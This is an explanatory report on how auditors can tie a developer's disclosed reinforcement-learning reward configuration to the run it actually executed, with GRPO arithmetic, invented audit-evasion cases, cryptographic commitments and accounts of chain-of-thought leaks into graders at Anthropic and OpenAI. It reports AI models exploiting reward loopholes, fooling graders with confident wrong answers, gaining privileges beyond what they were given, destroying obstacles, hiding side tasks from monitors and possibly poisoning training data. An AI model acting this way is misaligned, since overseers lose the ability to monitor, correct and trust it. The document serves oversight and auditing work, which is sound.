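# Linking a disclosed reward configuration to the reinforcement learning run that was executed

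## How a reward configuration acts on a training run, and where disclosure and execution can part

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores rather than on texts to imitate. The model answers a prompt, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned language from large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", so what the model learns depends greatly on what the graders measure and how heavily each measurement counts. For example, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a model update of April 25, 2025 that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up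 and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery and over-agreement.

A developer that wants outsiders to judge such choices can disclose its reward configuration, which is everything that determines the reward and its effect on the model. It consists of the code, the weight on each score, the penalties, the graders' versions and instructions, the inputs they receive, the normalisation and any schedule for changing these during training. Even a careful, complete disclosure can describe a different run from the one that produced the model. An auditor, the party that checks the developer's claim, therefore looks for binding, which is evidence that makes it hard for the disclosed and executed configurations to differ unnoticed.

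### One step of training

Engineers call the model being trained the policy. An episode consists of one prompt, the policy's full response (including any tool use), and the reward for that response.

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a group of responses to each one. Graders then score every response on several reward components, such as whether the answer is correct, how much a typical user would like it, or how long it is. The reward code multiplies each component by its weight and adds up the results. Even simple recipes tend to include more than their main formula. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) defines its training objective with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, and its description of the training loop adds cosine scaling and checks on the answer's format. The paper discloses these additions, but a reader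 who looked only at the objective would misunderstand the reward.

The next operation turns rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse a response did than its neighbours. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the neighbours are the other responses to the same prompt. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on reasoning about video, defines the advantage of response i as

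A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + δ)

where r_i is the response's reward, r̄ the mean reward of the group, σ the group's standard deviation and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The advantages then steer the change to the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the quantity that the training software tries to increase:

J = average over the group of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β × D_KL(policy ‖ reference)

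The ratio ρ_i is the probability of response i under the current policy, divided by its probability under the slightly older copy of the policy that generated it. If the advantage is positive, making the response more likely raises J, but with ε at 0.1 the gain stops once the response is 10 percent more likely than it was under the older copy. If the advantage is negative, making the response less likely raises J, until it is 10 percent less likely.

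The last term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this phase of training. The KL coefficient β (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, the measure of distance) sets how heavily this movement is penalized, but the strength of the restraint also depends on how the term is implemented. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, argues from other researchers' derivations that nearly all GRPO code handles this term badly. According to Verma, the usual estimate of the KL distance gives a biased gradient when included in the loss and hardly restrains the policy even at a sensible β. Verma recommends subtracting a different estimate from the reward instead. If that is right, two developers can disclose the same β and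 still restrain their policies to quite different degrees.

### A worked example

Take a developer that discloses this reward:

R = 1.0 × correctness + 0.5 × preference − 0.2 × length penalty

Correctness is 0 or 1. The preference score and the length penalty both range from 0 to 1, and the longest answers get a penalty of 1. The policy generates four responses to one question, with the following results.

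| Response | Correctness | Preference | Length penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.19 |

The mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.461, so response 1 has a normalized reward of (1.20 − 0.65) / 0.461, or about 1.19. The update makes responses 1 and 2 more likely and responses 3 and 4 less likely. Response 3 becomes less likely even though it has the highest preference score of the four, because correctness counts for more in the reward.

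Even here, the phrase "group-normalised" does not specify how the standard deviation is calculated. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* divides the summed squared deviations by the number of responses, which gives the figures in the table. Many statistics libraries divide by that number minus one by default, which changes the advantages to 1.03, 0.66, −0.66 and −1.03. The ranking stays the same, but the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty falls by about 13 percent.

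Normalisation also means that some changes to the configuration have no effect, while others affect only certain prompts. Doubling all three component weights or adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and only the KL term still acts on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* points out that this holds even if every response is wrong. If four responses tie on correctness and preference and differ only in length, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length weight, so a weight of 0.02 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.2. The size of that weight matters only when the responses also differ on another component.

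### From the disclosed text to the final model

Six steps connect the formula the developer publishes to the model people use: the disclosed text, the code artefact (the files and settings the developer keeps under a version number), the code that ran, the rewards computed, the weight updates, and the final checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights and the optimiser's internal state at one point in training. An auditor wants to connect each step to the next, and each connection can fail in its own way.

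The text can differ from the code because it is shorter and leaves things out. The stored code can differ from the code that ran because training software collects its settings from several places. A value typed at launch can override the value in the configuration file. Verma describes environment variables that an engineer sets in a personal shell but that the worker processes of a distributed run don't inherit, so a fix that works when the engineer tries it by hand does nothing in the real run. Library defaults can also change what runs. The same recipe gives different numbers in the training frameworks TRL, veRL and Open-R1 because each has its own default way of averaging the loss.

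Even honest researchers can lose the record of exactly how a run was launched. For *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, the researchers reviewed their own training of a 27-billion-parameter model. They used saved arguments, logs, source manifests and compiled program files from the time of training to establish that the checkpoints at step 100 were complete, but the exact launch arguments were gone.

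During the run, the code may compute rewards from inputs nobody intended, and correct rewards may still lead to wrong updates. Verma lists a bug in veRL where, if a response has no end marker, the software counts the padding after the text as part of the response. This distorts the KL term, the advantage normalisation and the loss, but the run continues without an error message. The developer also chooses which saved checkpoint to release, and can train it further first.

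Some researchers now keep records meant to join several of these links. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on training language models under a budget, has a checklist of "receipts" that record the source code version, whether it had uncommitted edits, a digest of the configuration, a log of executed actions and the evaluator's output, and tie these to the paper's reported metrics. This is much more than most papers offer, but tying a configuration to reported metrics is weaker than tying it to a set of model weights, and the developer writes every receipt.

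### Hashes, signatures and Merkle roots

Most attempts to strengthen the chain rely on a few basic tools from cryptography.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing 0.2 to 0.02 in the file gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a configuration before a run and later give the file to an auditor, who hashes it and compares the two values. A published value that fixes a document without revealing it is called a commitment. If the file is short and its contents are guessable, the developer has to add a random string before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash the likely candidates and find the match.

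A signer computes a digital signature from a file and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. It does not show whether the file's contents are true or when the file was signed.

A Merkle root identifies a large collection the way a hash identifies one file. Software hashes every item, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until a single value remains. For the four responses in the example, it hashes together the hashes of responses 1 and 2, does the same for 3 and 4, and hashes the two results together to get the root. To prove that response 3 belongs to the collection, the developer gives the auditor response 3, the hash of response 4 and the joint hash of responses 1 and 2, which the auditor uses to recompute the root. The proof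 stays short as the collection grows, and checking one episode out of a million takes only about twenty hashes.

These tools protect a record against later changes, but they can't ensure that it was true when written, because a false log can be hashed in the same way as an accurate one. The system in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) writes every training event, including each optimiser update, into a hash chain, where each entry's hash also covers the previous entry. A verifier recomputes the chain from the raw records, and a single mismatch invalidates the whole run. However, the paper states that its audit doesn't certify the original training process, the configuration of the training software or the optimiser's state.

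### Who or what causes the mismatch

The same wrong number can come from a typing error, sabotage or a decision by management. The cause matters because it determines which records an auditor can trust.

When disclosure and execution differ by mistake, nobody has falsified the records and people are willing to help, but nobody knows there is anything to look for. Verma describes a fault in which the reward function fails and returns no value, and the trainer scores the response as 0 without warning. If that happened to response 1 in the example, its advantage would fall from 1.19 to −0.90, and the update would make the best of the four answers less likely. Verma's evidence comes from small runs and public bug reports, so it shows that such faults exist and go unnoticed, but gives little indication of how common they are at large developers.

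An insider is someone who can change the code or the launch settings and acts without the developer's knowledge. Insiders can write to some logs but not others, so it is important to know who could write to each one. The developer's interests align with the auditor's here. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic cannot definitively rule out data poisoning or other intentional corruption of its training data. The insider could also be an AI model. Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and as an autonomous agent, and the report lists poisoning future models' training data as one way such a model could do damage, though it rates the overall risk as very low.

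Auditors have the least evidence to rely on when the developer organisation itself deceives them, because it owns the machines, logs and signing keys and can produce consistent records for a run that never took place. Useful evidence then has to come from a source the developer doesn't control or be impractical to fabricate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, grades audits by level of assurance. For "limited assurance", auditors spend a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value. "Moderate assurance" can expose negligence and sloppiness, but the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they would miss undisclosed training runs. "High assurance" catches most concealment, provided that nobody has compromised the monitoring. Only "very high assurance", with hardware attestation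 and tamper-evident logs throughout, is meant to withstand a well-resourced organisation that sets out to cheat, and the proposal called that level infeasible as of January 2026. The scale doesn't fit the case of a lone insider acting without the company's knowledge well, because the company may believe everything it tells the auditors and still be wrong.

### Four test cases

Four invented cases show how methods of binding differ in what they can detect. In each case, the developer has disclosed the formula in the worked example. None of the cases depends on a motive.

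In the *changed weight* case, the disclosed text and the stored code both give the length penalty a weight of 0.2, but someone sets it to 0.02 at launch. The rewards in the example become 1.29, 1.18, 0.39 and 0.10, and the advantages become 1.08, 0.87, −0.69 and −1.26. No response's advantage turns from positive to negative, but response 2, which is correct and long, gains a little, and response 4, the shortest, loses a little. Over thousands of groups, the policy would probably drift towards longer answers. Throughout the run, every episode with a length penalty above zero gets a slightly wrong reward.

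In the *leaked input* case, the formula and all the weights match the disclosure, but in 8 percent of episodes a grader receives a field that the disclosure excludes, such as the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer. The 8 percent figure comes from a real error that Anthropic reported. Suppose the extra field raises the preference score of response 2 from 0.4 to 0.6. Its reward rises to 1.10, which is what the disclosed formula gives for a score of 0.6, so the arithmetic is correct even though the input is wrong. The stored code may contain the same fault, in which case it matches the code that ran, and both differ from the disclosure's text.

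With the *hidden term*, an undisclosed bonus enters the reward in 0.1 percent of episodes, for instance whenever an answer mentions a particular product. The bonus may be in the reward code or in a separate service that the code calls. If response 4 receives a bonus of 0.5, its advantage rises from −1.19 to −0.50. Response 3's advantage falls from −0.76 to −1.36, even though its own reward is correct, because advantages are calculated by comparing rewards within the group. Minor reward terms can have effects that even the developer is slow to trace. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed a reward signal that favoured mentions of goblins and similar creatures, and that GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. The report doesn't establish whether a term applied in only one episode out of a thousand would be enough to have such an effect.

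*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the audit of a reinforcement learning run across 147 training environments. A round of checks took place every one to three days and covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. If a session counts as an episode, the leaked input would affect 800 to 8,000 episodes per round (8%), and the hidden term would affect 10 to 100 (0.1%).

In the case of *undeclared steps*, the configuration, rewards and updates all match the disclosure up to the last recorded checkpoint, but someone then trains that checkpoint further under another reward and releases the result. An auditor could reconstruct the recorded run correctly and still end up with a different model from the one released. *Frontier AI Auditing* places at moderate assurance a check that compares statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. This helps if the auditor has the last recorded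 checkpoint, but if the developer supplies the further-trained model for testing, the signatures match and the check does not reveal the extra steps.

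## What has to be bound: the declared reward and the effective reward

The declared reward is the one the developer publishes, and the effective reward is the signal that reached the model's weight updates. The component weights alone do not determine the effective reward, so a developer can publish the three weights of the worked example correctly and still leave outsiders unable to tell what the training favoured.

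### Multiplying all the weights

Write the reward of response i as

r_i = w₁s_i1 + w₂s_i2 + w₃s_i3

where each s is the response's score on one component and each w is that component's weight, with a minus sign for a penalty. Now multiply every weight by the same positive number c. Every reward in the group becomes c times as large, and so do the group's mean and standard deviation. The advantage becomes

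A_i = (c r_i − c r̄) / (cσ + δ) = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + δ/c)

When δ is negligible, c cancels out and only the ratios between the weights matter, which is why doubling the weights in the first section changed nothing. If an auditor finds rewards ten times larger than the disclosed formula predicts, with the ratios intact, the disclosure was careless but the run still used the declared training signal. The cancellation fails only when rewards are very small. With δ at 0.0001 and c at 0.001, the example's standard deviation falls from 0.461 to 0.000461, and the advantages shrink by about 18 percent.

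Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation and use A_i = r_i − r̄. Multiplying the weights by c then multiplies every advantage by c, and the training objective from the first section becomes

J = c × (average clipped term) − β × D_KL = c × [average clipped term − (β/c) × D_KL]

The expression in square brackets is the objective for the original weights with a KL coefficient of β/c. Doubling all the weights therefore has the same effect as halving β, except that the factor c in front also enlarges each update, much as a higher learning rate would. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, which cancels most of that factor. The factor can still matter if the training software also caps the gradient's size, because larger gradients exceed the cap more often.

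Modest changes to the weights or β can have a large effect on the policy. In theory, the policy that best balances reward against KL distance gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). Responses 1 and 2 in the example differ in reward by 0.20. At a β of 0.1, this policy multiplies the reference model's odds of response 1 over response 2 by e², or about 7.4. Doubling the weights raises the factor to e⁴, or about 55, and so does cutting β to 0.05. Real runs stop well short of this policy, but the weights and β trade off in the same way during training.

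The effect of rescaling the weights also depends on where the software applies the KL penalty. Verma, cited in the first section, advises subtracting a KL estimate from the reward instead of including it in the loss. If the trainer subtracts it before normalising, multiplying the weights by c gives response i a reward of c(w₁s_i1 + w₂s_i2 + w₃s_i3) − βk_i, where k_i is its KL estimate. Dividing this by c doesn't change the advantages, but it turns β into β/c. With group normalisation, rescaling the weights is therefore harmless when the KL term is in the loss, but changes the strength of the penalty when the term is in the reward.

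Even with the KL term in the loss, group normalisation makes the effective strength of β vary between groups. Dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect on the balance between reward and KL penalty as multiplying β by σ. In the worked example, the effective coefficient is 0.461β per point of raw reward. If the four responses tied on correctness and preference and differed only in their length penalties, σ would be 0.071, and the KL term would count about 6.5 times less against each point of reward.

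### The worked example under other settings

The next table gives the advantages of the same four responses under five settings. The first column uses the disclosed weights, and only the second and third columns change any weight.

| Response | As disclosed | All weights doubled | Length weight 0.02 | Each component normalised first | Reward capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
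| 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 3 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.69 | −0.34 | −0.74 |
| 4 | −1.19 | −1.19 | −1.26 | −1.43 | −1.23 |

The third column shows the changed weight case. Only one weight falls, so the ratios change and no adjustment of β can compensate. Without the division by the standard deviation, responses 1 and 3 would keep the same advantages, because their length penalty of 0.5 equals the group average. Response 2 would gain 0.09 and response 4 would lose 0.09. With the division, changing the one weight changes all four advantages.

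In the fourth column, the software normalises each component within the group before applying the weights, and then normalises the sum. In this group, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, preference 0.224 and the length penalty 0.354. Dividing each component by its standard deviation turns the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.2 into 2, 2.24 and 0.57 per point of raw score. A point of preference now counts for slightly more than a point of correctness, although the developer still truthfully reports that correctness has twice the weight. The conversion also differs between groups because their standard deviations differ. Developers have reason to normalise this way, because it stops a component with a wide range from drowning out the others. But the description "normalised rewards" fits both the first column and the fourth.

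The last column caps the total reward at 1, a form of clipping that engineers use to keep outliers from dominating an update. Responses 1 and 2, both correct, now get the same reward, so training no longer favors response 1 for being shorter and better liked. A cap also makes the scale of the weights matter, not just their ratios. If someone doubles all the weights and leaves the cap at 1, response 3's advantage goes from −0.74 to −0.30, because the rewards of the two correct answers can't rise with the rest.

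In this group, cutting the length weight to a tenth changes each advantage by at most 0.11, while swapping the order of weighting and normalising changes one by 0.42. An auditor who verified the three weights exactly but not the normalisation would therefore leave the more important setting unchecked.

### Values that change during the run

A disclosed β may be only a starting value. Many trainers can use an adaptive KL controller, which adjusts β to hold the policy near a target distance from the reference model. A common version computes

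β_next = β × (1 + 0.1e)

where e is the relative gap between the measured KL distance and the target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the distance stays more than 20 percent above the target, β grows by 2 percent at every step and is about seven times its starting value after 100 steps.

The controller also undoes part of the second scaling result. Doubling the weights without normalisation pushes the policy away from the reference model faster, so the measured distance rises and the controller raises β. After enough steps, the balance between reward and penalty may be close to what it would have been without the doubling. The binding therefore needs to cover the controller's target, its update rule and limits, and the values β took during the run, since the starting value gives little information about the penalty that was applied.

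Some evidence suggests that the KL setting affects whether a model's written reasoning matches its actions, as well as the pace of training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained language models in a coding environment with known loopholes, and the models learned to exploit these despite being told not to. The model's written reasoning matched what it then did in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. A difference between two runs is thin evidence, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. If the pattern holds, though, an undisclosed change to β, which looks like a technical detail, could alter how far a reader can trust the model's reasoning.

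Component weights can also follow a schedule. Suppose the weight on a length penalty rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 over the first 1,000 steps of a 2,000-step run and then stays there. A disclosed weight of 0.2 would describe only the second half of the run. Disclosing the average, 0.15, would also be inadequate, because the policy generates its own training data, so a penalty that arrives late acts on a model that has already learned to write at length. An auditor who recomputes a reward needs the step number as well as the formula.

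### Environments and graders

The worked example uses one formula for every prompt, but large developers train on many environments, each a family of tasks with its own reward code. The mix of environments is therefore part of the reward configuration. During the development of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added several environments after staff saw the model misbehave in internal use. These penalised behaviour such as gaining privileges the model hadn't been given or destroying things to get around an obstacle. They gave no reward for completing the task, to avoid encouraging subtler versions of the same behaviour. A single list of weights could not describe training that combined these environments with ones that do reward completion.

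How much each environment counts also depends on normalisation. Without division by the standard deviation, an environment scored from 0 to 10 produces advantages ten times as large as the same environment scored from 0 to 1. With it, every group whose rewards differ contributes advantages of the same typical size, so an environment's weight depends on how many such groups it has. In a batch with 900 groups of coding problems and 100 of office tasks, if all the responses tie in 600 of the coding groups, those groups contribute nothing and coding's share of the signal drops from 90 to 75 percent. This share shifts as the policy improves and more groups become all correct, even if no setting changes.

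Graders need the same attention as weights, because a weight's effect depends on the scores it multiplies. If the preference grader in the example is replaced with a newer version that ranks the four responses identically but spreads its scores half as widely (0.55, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.35), the advantages change exactly as if the preference weight had been cut from 0.5 to 0.25. Revising the same grader's instructions can do this as easily as switching to a new model. More often, the change will be uneven, favoring some kinds of answer over others. Anthropic mentions an exploit in which the policy states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader model accepts it. Whether this earns a high score depends on the grader's version and prompt, and the training monitor that Anthropic tested against known exploits did not catch it reliably.

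Finally, the configuration has to specify which fields each grader receives. Two leading developers have reported mismatches like the one in the leaked input case.

### Anthropic's exposed chains of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer. Developers and outside researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This monitoring works less well if the reasoning affects the reward, because the policy may learn to write reasoning that scores well with the grader and leave out whatever lowers its score. Some companies therefore say they keep the chain of thought away from graders. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model's evaluations, to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

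The April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had let reward code receive chains of thought in about 8 percent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, preference models, which estimate how much people would like a response, also received them. Anthropic traced the error to three areas: using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported it as a mistake, and none of the critics cited here suggests tampering.

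Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, a model must carry out a hidden side task without being detected. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the rise can't be attributed to the error. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and performance did not drop. This is evidence against the model hiding a code in its wording, but it doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning.

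Later counting changed the figures. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's estimates from August 2026 of the share of episodes that leaked reasoning and that the company then trained on:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

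thezvi treats these as lower bounds and calls the situation worse than previously thought. That is true of the number of models, though the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April. The new wording counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain the drop. The table also corrects a common reading of the April report, in which the 8 percent applied to Opus 4.6 as well.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had several times believed it had removed nearly all the leaks and then found more. According to thezvi, the company now thinks, again based on SHADE-Arena, that the exposure made it substantially harder for overseers to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, but it sees no sign that the reasoning has become less faithful. A news item on Webull reports that new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1 percent. Even if they succeed, the exposure could still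 be about as frequent as the bonus in the hidden term case.

The same August report describes a mismatch in supervised training, where the model imitates example texts. Anthropic had built a dataset in which the model's earlier turns contained bad behaviour and a later turn admitted it. The training was meant to teach only the confession. The dataset was as intended, but a bug gave every one of the model's turns a weight of 1, so the model learned the bad behaviour too. At that stage it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue harmful text presented as its own. Anthropic fixed the bug and, for the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, restarted training from a point before the misweighted data.

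Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, criticised Anthropic after the April disclosure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error that exposed reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that error, and Redwood argues it should have changed its procedures then. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, but apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this, so there was no clear declaration for the execution to depart from.

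Redwood suspects that many teams built environments in parallel and nobody had the job of checking all of them for this mistake, though it admits this is speculation. It estimates that one person could have noticed the error in the 4.6 models in a few hours by inspecting a random sample of grader inputs, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. The much rarer error would have been harder to find that way, and Redwood thinks it could still have mattered because it came at the end of the run.

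Redwood Research itself acknowledges limits to the criticism. Anthropic's safety case for the model didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so the company may take more care over the parts it does rely on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood also guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He gives more weight to the fact that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, where ordinary grading affects that reasoning.

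### OpenAI's accidental grading

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had received that reasoning. The company had built an automated system to detect such cases and had used it to check past training runs. Before publishing, OpenAI staff shared a draft of their findings with Redwood Research for criticism and added information in response. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives the affected share as 1.5 percent of trajectories (episodes, in the terms used here) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer could not tell whether that was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of the portion in which the faulty grading took place, so it remains unclear how long the faulty grading lasted.

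OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much harm. It compared the scores that the affected graders gave with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. Its monitorability score, which measures how well an overseer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning, also stayed about constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

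Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts concern small effects. OpenAI had shown that graders with and without access to the reasoning disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If two such graders disagree 3 percent of the time, which Redwood thinks is plausible, the comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1 percent of the scores.

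A small effect could matter if it were concentrated on worrying reasoning. Suppose the policy mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only in those. Since 1.5 percent of all episodes were affected, this comes to 15 episodes in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times as high, which would fit a mention rate of 1 percent.) The policy might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, leaving the monitorability score unchanged. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things at perhaps 3 percent.

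Whether a model could learn anything from so few episodes depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. For illustration, Redwood Research assumes ten trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. If the leak changed 1 percent of the scores in 1.5 percent of the episodes, it would have affected 1.5 billion tokens, more than most academic experiments on the question use in total. The reviewer also assumes that a signal's influence is proportional to its share of the variation in reward, as it would be under the simplest training methods. Group normalisation could give a faint signal more influence than that. If four responses tie on everything else and the leak lowers the reward of one by a hundredth of a point, that response gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had lost a whole point.

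OpenAI had tried to answer the question of scale with experiments that deliberately graded reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties of reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change much. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but asked OpenAI to test whether a rare admission of bad intent might respond to training at a different speed. The reviewer also asked for a more direct measure, which is the average difference between the rewards given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. That would measure the gap between the declared and the effective reward on a scale relevant to the updates.

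The review also cautions against treating this one leak as decisive. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any habits of concealment, and rewarding only the final answer can still change the reasoning that leads to it. Both effects might be larger than the effect of a grader receiving the wrong field in 1.5 percent of episodes.

How reassuring OpenAI's evidence is depends on how much a reader trusts the company. Redwood Research considers OpenAI's post very reasonable if the reader assumes that the missing details would support its conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" if the reader suspects that the company chose what to report in order to reassure.

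## Configuration hashes, signed commits and public logs

The easiest way for a developer to fix its reward configuration before a run is to publish a commitment to it. The commitment has to cover far more than the component weights, so the developer collects every setting in one file, hashes the file along with the software it refers to, signs the result and posts it to a public log.

### From scattered settings to one hash

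An engineer first resolves the configuration by writing out every value the run will use, including defaults. If a settings file omits the KL coefficient, the GRPO trainer in the TRL library uses 0, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, so the run has no KL penalty. EasyDeL's *grpo config*, a reference page for another training library, gives a default of 0.04. A hash of the unresolved file would therefore match two different runs.

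Leaving out the reward weights is just as risky, because every weight then becomes 1, according to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*. In the worked example, if the reward code itself subtracts the length penalty, response 2 (correct but long) would then earn 0.4, barely more than the 0.3 for response 3 (incorrect). Values typed at launch and environment variables can also change the settings, so the engineer should resolve the file as late as possible, after the software has merged all of these.

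The file then needs a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing the same content. The numbers 0.2 and 0.20 are equal, but files containing them have unrelated hashes. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define such a form for JSON, a common text format for settings. Software sorts the names alphabetically, removes the spaces between items and writes every number in one way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, and with the minus sign for the length penalty left to the reward code, the weights in the worked example become:

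`{"beta":0.04,"weights":{"correctness":1,"length_penalty":0.2,"preference":0.5}}`

The rules preserve the order of lists because it can be meaningful. If a trainer reads the weights as a plain list and matches them to reward functions by position, the file must also record the order of those functions.

Next, the engineer adds identifiers for everything the settings act on. For the code, this is usually the hash of a commit in the version-control system Git, which covers the saved files and the versions before them. Many repositories still compute this hash with SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have constructed collisions, so a careful engineer also records a SHA-256 hash of the files. The engineer then adds the hash of the container image (the packaged system files and libraries in which the code runs), the exact versions of any other libraries, and hashes of the graders' weights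 and prompts.

If the configuration names a grader only by a web address or as "latest", the grader can change without changing the configuration's hash. A format for hashing the grader itself already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signed list of file hashes that can cover a model's weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. The format doesn't yet have standard fields for how the model was trained, but its designers plan to add them.

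### What the signature and the log add

The hash identifies the exact content of the configuration, and a signature shows which key holder approved it. Git lets people sign individual commits, but a commit's date comes from the committer's computer, so the committer can set it to any value. The signature also covers only committed files, so it leaves out uncommitted edits and values typed at launch.

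Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces long-lived keys with temporary ones. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job or an employee proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. The model-signing tool is for finished models, but Sigstore's general signing program can sign any file, including a reward configuration.

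A transparency log is an append-only list, so it establishes the order in which entries were added and, with a timestamp, the time. The log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, and a short proof shows that each new tree still contains the old one, so anyone who kept an earlier root could detect a deleted or reordered entry. The operator could still show different trees to different people. Outside witnesses make this harder by checking and countersigning each new root. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that witnessing would be added to Rekor, Sigstore's log.

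Rekor v2 no longer returns a signed timestamp with each entry, so the user has to get one from a separate timestamp authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that signs for this log only if a timestamp authority is available. Rekor v2 doesn't store the signed documents either, so the developer has to keep the configuration file and the log's proof of inclusion. Sigstore's *Rekor* mentions that organisations can run the log privately. A private log gives an outside auditor much weaker evidence, because a developer that controls its own log, with no witnesses, can rebuild it from scratch.

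### Hiding the values with a salt

A developer may want to commit to its configuration now and reveal it later, or only to an auditor, but a plain hash doesn't keep a guessable file secret. If outsiders know everything in the file except the KL coefficient, which has 1,000 plausible values, an ordinary processor can hash all 1,000 versions and find the match in a few milliseconds. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* illustrates the same attack with a hashed age, which an attacker can find by trying every number from 18 to 100.

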